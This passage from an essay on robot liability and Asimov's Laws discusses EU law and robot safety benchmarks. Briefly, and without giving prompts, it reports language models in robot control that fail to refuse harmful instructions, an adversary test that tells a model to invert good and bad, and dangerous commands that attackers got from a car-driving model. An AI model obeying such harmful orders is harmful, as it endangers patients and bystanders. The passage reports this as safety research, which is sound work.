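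The objection that legal personhood would put robots on the same level as people is the weakest of these, because a company is a legal person and nobody mistakes it for a human being. Moral hazard is a better objection, because the manufacturer has less reason to cap the care robot's lifting speed if the robot owes the €100,000. The patient gains little, since the money would still come from a fund or an insurer, and either could pay her without the robot being a legal person.

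### EU law since 2017

The Commission sent the Parliament a formal response in 2017 but never proposed the robotics directive. According to The Parliament Magazine, one argument against it, apparently the Commission's own, was that EU law already applied to robots through the rules on machinery, product safety and aviation. The Commission later revised general laws and proposed new ones on AI.

In October 2020 the Parliament tried again, with a resolution on civil liability for AI. This time it declared that AI systems did not need legal personality. It proposed making the operators of high-risk systems strictly liable, for up to €2 million in cases of death or injury, and requiring them to carry insurance. If the care robot had been on the list of high-risk systems, the patient could have claimed from its operator without proving a defect or negligence. The Commission did not adopt this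 scheme either.

In September 2022 the Commission proposed a narrower AI Liability Directive. National rules on fault would have stayed in place, but courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI and, under certain conditions, presumed that a defendant's fault had caused the harm. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. The patient's claim against the care home therefore still depends on national law.

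The AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, regulates safety rather than compensation and places duties on the companies and people who supply or use AI. Some of these duties resemble the Charter's license for designers: high-risk systems must keep logs and let a human stop them, and people must be told when they are dealing with an AI system unless it is obvious. Unlike the Charter, the Act carries fines. The high-risk duties do not yet apply to AI built into products such as care robots. The Act originally set August 2027 as their starting date, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed a later one.

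The Machinery Regulation of 2023 will replace the Machinery Directive on January 20, 2027. It requires an independent body to assess safety components whose behavior evolves through machine learning. If the software that limits the care robot's lifting speed is such a component, the manufacturer will not be able to certify it alone.

The new Product Liability Directive, adopted in October 2024, helps the patient most. It covers software, and courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning when they decide whether it is defective. Under a recital that fits her situation almost exactly, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behavior should remain liable for any harm that behavior causes. The manufacturer also cannot escape liability by arguing that the defect appeared after the sale if the cause was software still under its control.

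The claimant must still prove a defect, but the directive makes this easier. If her claim is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose its evidence, and must presume a defect if it refuses. The court must also presume a defect if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and she shows that a defect is likely. The manufacturer can try to rebut the presumption. In most cases it can also argue that the scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect, unless national law excludes that defense. If these arguments fail, the manufacturer is liable rather than the robot.

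Member states have until December 9, 2026, to write the directive into national law, and it covers only products placed on the market after that date. Robots placed on the market earlier remain under the 1985 rules, so two patients injured by identical machines could have different rights for years.

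## Whether Asimov's Laws can be read as duties on designers

Both the Parliament's sentence on Asimov's Laws and the EU's later statutes treat people as responsible for what robots do. It is less clear that the Laws can guide those people. A British group considered the Laws more than six years before the Parliament's vote and decided to write new rules instead.

### The British principles of 2010

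In September 2010 two British research councils, which fund engineering and the arts and humanities, held a retreat on robotics for people from technology, industry, the arts, law and the social sciences. Boden, Bryson and colleagues (2017), in *Principles of robotics*, reprint the five rules that the group put online in 2011. In short, they are:

1. Robots are tools with many uses. Nobody should design one mainly or only as a weapon, except for national security.
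2. Humans are the responsible agents, and robots are not. As far as practicable, people should design and operate robots to comply with existing law and rights, including privacy.
3. Robots are products, and designers should use processes that make them safe and secure.
4. Robots are manufactured artifacts. Designers should not use the illusion of feelings to exploit vulnerable users, and anyone should be able to tell that a robot is a machine.
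5. It should be possible to find out who is legally responsible for any robot.

The group thought Asimov's Laws were too prominent to ignore, but dropped them for several reasons. A robot can't know every way in which a person might come to harm, and it can't understand and obey every order when people themselves get confused about what instructions mean. Asimov's own stories are full of loopholes in the Laws. The group's main objection was that the Laws treat robots "as if they were people", when the humans who design and use robots "must be the actual subjects of any law". The commentary on the fifth rule says that a robot "is never legally responsible for anything". It suggests a register of responsible owners, like the one Britain keeps for cars but not for dogs or cats.

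These rules are also soft law. The group called them a living document to inform debate, although BS 8611, a British standard on the ethical design of robots, later incorporated them.

The European Parliament agreed with the British group about who is responsible, and its Charter on Robotics repeats the second British rule almost word for word. But the Parliament redirected Asimov's Laws from robots to the people responsible for them, while the British group wrote new rules for those people. The British approach is easier to follow. A manufacturer can see from the third British rule that it needs a sound design process, but it has to work out for itself what the Parliament wants it to do under "a robot must obey".

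### Nevejans's objections and Asimov's essay

The sharpest criticism of the sentence came from a study commissioned by the Parliament's own Legal Affairs Committee, *European Civil Law Rules in Robotics* (Nevejans, 2016). Nevejans called the Laws a "pseudo-legal literary tool" that Asimov deliberately left vague to make his plots more interesting. They therefore cannot serve as true legal principles, whether or not they can be written in machine code. She also argued that the draft misread the Laws, which governed only robots and "were never intended for humanity", so they cannot simply be applied to designers, producers and operators.

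Vagueness alone is a weak objection to reading Asimov's Laws as duties on designers, because lawyers often work with vague standards. Under EU law, for example, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people have a right to expect. Courts make such standards usable by applying them in many cases. Asimov's "harm" has no case law to clarify it, and the the stories that apply it show it going wrong.

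The objection about whom the Laws address is stronger, but Asimov partly answered it. In "The Three Laws", an essay in the magazine *Compute!* in November 1981, he wrote that the Laws apply "to every tool that human beings use". A tool should be safe to use. It should do its job unless that would endanger the user, and it should stay intact unless the job or someone's safety requires its destruction. An electrical fuse fits this description fairly well, because it carries current until the current becomes dangerous, then destroys itself to break the circuit.

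A fuse cannot obey a law, so on Asimov's account its designer has to satisfy the Laws. That is close to the Parliament's reading, and Nevejans's "never" is too strong if it covers everything Asimov wrote. But Asimov wrote the essay almost forty years after "Runaround", and in it he also predicted that people would use the Laws to govern robots flexible enough to choose among courses of action. Those robots would have to obey the Laws themselves. The essay supports the Parliament's idea that the Laws contain design requirements, but it doesn't turn them into legal duties, because a description of what people want from tools does not settle what a toolmaker owes when a tool fails.

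### Injury and rescue as duties on people

In *Law-abiding robots?*, a commentary on the draft report, Sandberg (2016) offered a quick translation of the Laws into duties for people. People must make sure that robots do not harm anyone, that they follow instructions (or do what they should), and that they avoid breaking expensive things such as themselves.

The First Law's ban on injuring humans translates best into a duty on designers, as a duty of product safety. For example, the maker of a care robot that lifts patients must not sell a machine that breaks their arms. This version improves on Asimov's absolute ban because product safety law accepts some risk. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) points out that a robot strictly following the First Law might refuse to perform life-saving surgery, because surgery injures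 the patient. Under a duty of product safety, a manufacturer can sell a surgical robot as long as it cuts safely.

The First Law's "through inaction" clause is much harder to read as a duty on designers. Suppose a patient falls in the corridor while the care robot is charging nearby. If the manufacturer sold the robot as a fall monitor, its failure to raise the alarm looks like an ordinary defect. If the manufacturer sold it only to lift people out of bed, a duty to rescue would require adding sensors, software and perhaps stronger arms for emergencies unrelated to the product's purpose. Some countries, such as France, oblige people to help a stranger in danger, though English law generally does not. But such a duty falls on a person who knows of the danger and can help, and the robot's designer probably doesn't know about the fall and is too far away to help.

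The clause also sets no limit on the effort it requires. The philosopher James Moor imagined a robot that obeys it by roaming the world to prevent harm. Nick Bostrom, another philosopher, noted in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that there is always some way to make harm to humans slightly less likely, so a robot that had to minimize the risk would never act on the other Laws. A designer would face a similar problem, because they could always add another sensor.

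Rescuing people can also conflict with what they want, and the First Law, read literally, overrides their refusal. Boden and colleagues discuss a care robot that monitors a vulnerable person day and night and sends the data to a hospital. They argue that designers must balance the medical benefit against the person's privacy and right to refuse treatment. Nevejans's proposed ethical principles likewise include respect for a person's refusal of care by a robot.

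The Parliament's footnote also includes the Zeroth Law, and "humanity" is an even worse fit for a court claim than "harm". Nobody can sue on humanity's behalf over a badly designed lifting robot, as an injured patient could. The nearest duty on people would be a limit on dangerous research, such as the strict outside control that Nevejans called for in work on self-replicating robots.

### Orders and self-preservation as duties on people

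Read as a duty on designers, the Second Law requires them to make robots controllable, much as South Korea's standards agency interpreted it. But Asimov's robots must obey "human beings", without any limit on which ones, so a visitor, a thief or a confused patient could order a care robot about. No sensible manufacturer would build one that way. In 2009 the engineers Robin Murphy and David Woods proposed that a robot should instead respond to humans "as appropriate for their roles". A nurse could then tell the robot to lift a patient, a patient could tell it to stop, and a visitor could do neither, except perhaps in an emergency.

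The Second Law's exception for harmful orders works only if the robot recognizes the danger. In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, Nakao and Takemoto (2026) tested whether language models controlling a robotic health attendant would refuse harmful instructions. On average, the models failed to do so in 54.4 percent of cases. They refused openly destructive orders more often than plausible ones, such as an order to tamper with a device or delay an emergency response. The median failure rate was 23.7 percent for companies' proprietary models and 72.8 percent for models that anyone can download. Adding safety instructions to the prompt helped only modestly, and mainly with the worst models. Because the danger here was too much obedience, a designer who treated the Second Law as a goal in itself could make the robot less safe.

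The Second Law makes even less sense as a duty on operators, whom the Parliament also named, because the operator, here the care home, gives the orders. The care home can have a duty to give careful orders and to train its staff, but the Second Law contains neither duty.

Self-preservation becomes durability, which manufacturers and owners already want for commercial reasons. It is not obvious to whom a designer would owe a legal duty to make a robot durable. If the robot wears out early, the care home can complain under its contract of sale. Where a robot's survival affects other people, the concern is usually that it will protect itself too well, as the expensive robot in "Runaround" did. The British group deleted a phrase that would have let manufacturers or owners give robots "self-defence" capabilities, such as built-in tasers against thieves. Boden and colleagues note that the deletion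 went further than existing law, under which the only question would be whether the owner had committed a crime such as assault without a reasonable excuse.

Read as duties on designers, Asimov's Laws mostly require that robots be safe products and that people be able to control them. The British rules and the Parliament's own Charter state both requirements more clearly. The rescue clause, obedience to anyone and self-preservation need so much rewriting that little of Asimov's original remains.

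### Whether the Laws can be put into a machine

The Parliament's stated reason for its reading was that the Laws "cannot be converted into machine code". Sandberg called this claim "simultaneously insightful and wrong-headed". It is insightful because nobody can program the Laws as usually stated, which he thought many critics of AI safety research failed to understand. But it overlooks the parts of moral and legal codes that engineers can build into software. They can program a self-driving car to try to follow traffic rules, for instance. They can also design a robot so that its plans provably obey certain principles, though Sandberg warned that this would mean giving up unverifiable methods such as deep neural networks.

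Newer robots run on large neural networks, and their makers give them rules in ordinary language. Sermanet and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, recall that in 2009 roboticists dismissed Asimov's Laws because "they are in English – how the heck do you program that?" By 2025 English was no longer an obstacle, because a developer could put a list of rules, which the team calls a constitution, at the start of the text given to a model that processes both words and images. The model then checks proposed actions against the rules.

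The team tested this on its ASIMOV benchmark, a set of questions about whether an instruction is undesirable in a given situation. A model generated the situations from photographs of homes and offices, injury reports from American hospitals, and ethical dilemmas, some from science fiction. The score is the percentage of answers that match human judgments. In a second, "adversary" test, the researchers told the model being tested to swap its ideas of good and bad but still obey its constitution, to see how much protection the written rules gave on their own. The results below are for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro.

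| Rules given to the model | Normal test | Adversary test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 85.1% | 65.1% |
| Three Laws after ten rounds of automatic amendment | 81.5% | 54.0% |
| 32 generated rules based on science fiction, amended twice | 85.8% | 78.9% |
| 128 generated rules based on images, amended ten times | 87.7% | 80.9% |

The Three Laws raised scores by only 1.5 points in the normal test, and the comparison is not quite fair because the model without rules had to decide whether an instruction was undesirable, which is more ambiguous than whether it breaks a rule. On the injury questions alone, the Laws lowered Gemini's score from 89.7 to 87.6 percent but raised that of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo from 90.6 to 92.0. They seem to add little when a model already behaves well. They help much more when its judgment is corrupted, though longer and more specific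 lists help even more. The best list ran to about 298,000 characters, which would take a human reviewer a long time to read.

To amend a rule, a language model invents a case that breaks it and then rewrites the rule to cover that case. This improved many of the generated lists of rules but made Asimov's Laws worse. In a separate test, a second model checked seven dangerous commands that attackers had got from a model driving a car, such as to hit a pedestrian or drive off a bridge. It caught five when given Asimov's four Laws. It caught all seven with the same prompting aids and no list of rules, and also with an amended version of the four Laws. Seven cases are too few to rank the lists, but they give little reason to think Asimov's wording is especially effective.

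Developers can now paste the Laws into a prompt. *Emergent Alignment* (2026) does so word for word and asks a model to grade answers as ethical, neutral or non-ethical. The Parliament's claim is therefore out of date if it means that a machine cannot use the Laws at all, but it still holds if it means that nobody can guarantee a machine will keep them. Michael Anissimov, who worked at an AI safety think tank, drew this distinction in a 2004 essay quoted by Inside Science, writing that it is "not so straightforward" to turn statements into a mind that follows them. In a live demonstration, Sermanet and colleagues' model refused to let someone cut a banana because its rules protected fragile objects. The researchers warn that no constitution can be perfect and that theirs are for research, not for uses that require safety guarantees.

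A robot also has to recognize which objects a rule covers. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) tested this with ASIMOV-2.0, a successor to the first benchmark. Models received a written limit, such as a ban on lifting anything over 20 kilograms, and had to point to the objects in a picture that a robot could safely handle. Across 164 such tasks, the major models of September 2025 broke the limit between 38.6 and 75 percent of the time. After extra training on only 200 examples, one of Google's robotics models broke it less often than any of them, so the weakness may not last.

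The same benchmark includes a test of something like Asimov's inaction clause. Models watch a short video of an accident and name the last moment when a robot could have prevented it. Gemini 2.5 Pro was off by 0.75 seconds on average, and came within half a second of the human answer in 56 percent of the videos. A manufacturer could turn this test into a measurable requirement for a robot whose job includes preventing falls.

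In July 2026 Google released Gemini Robotics ER 2, which plans a robot's tasks and hands control of its movements to other models. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, report that it stops a humanoid robot when a person comes near and resumes work once the area is clear, and that it follows safety instructions better than its predecessor and rival models. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, introduced another benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests whether such a model refuses unsafe actions and asks a human for help when it is uncertain.

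### Whether human responsibility depends on machine code

Suppose the care robot's manufacturer gives it Asimov's Laws in English, and it follows them in 9,999 lifts out of 10,000. In the remaining lift it breaks a patient's arm. On a literal reading of the Parliament's sentence, the manufacturer could argue that the Laws are no longer directed at it because they are now in the machine. No court should accept this argument, because the company chose the model, wrote the rules and decided how much testing was enough. It would be just as responsible if the robot had followed the Laws perfectly but they had been the wrong rules for the job.

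The conclusion about human responsibility therefore doesn't need the premise about machine code. The British group reached it because it regarded robots as tools. Nevejans reached it because she thought a machine without consciousness or a will of its own could not take part in legal life without a human behind it. Someone who thinks robots may one day be moral agents could reject both arguments for those future robots, but that dispute is about what robots are, not whether programmers can put the laws into code. Delvaux had at least raised the question of what robots are in her deleted clause on self-awareness.

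What lawmakers should require of manufacturers depends partly on whether engineers can install a rule against harm and prove that it works. If they could, a statute could order them to do so. While they can't, the law also has to require speed limits, emergency stops and records of what the robot did. Google's robotics team already combines the two approaches. According to *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), its models reason about safety before acting, while separate low-level systems handle tasks such as collision avoidance. Someone must also decide what a robot may do in a particular building. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for certifying robots, identifies this as a gap in ASIMOV-Agentic.

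Google's terms leave much of the responsibility with the customer. *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), a Google DeepMind model card, forbids users to rely on the company's robotics models for safety-critical work, such as healthcare. A care home that used one to lift patients would be breaking the terms, however well the robot followed its written rules.
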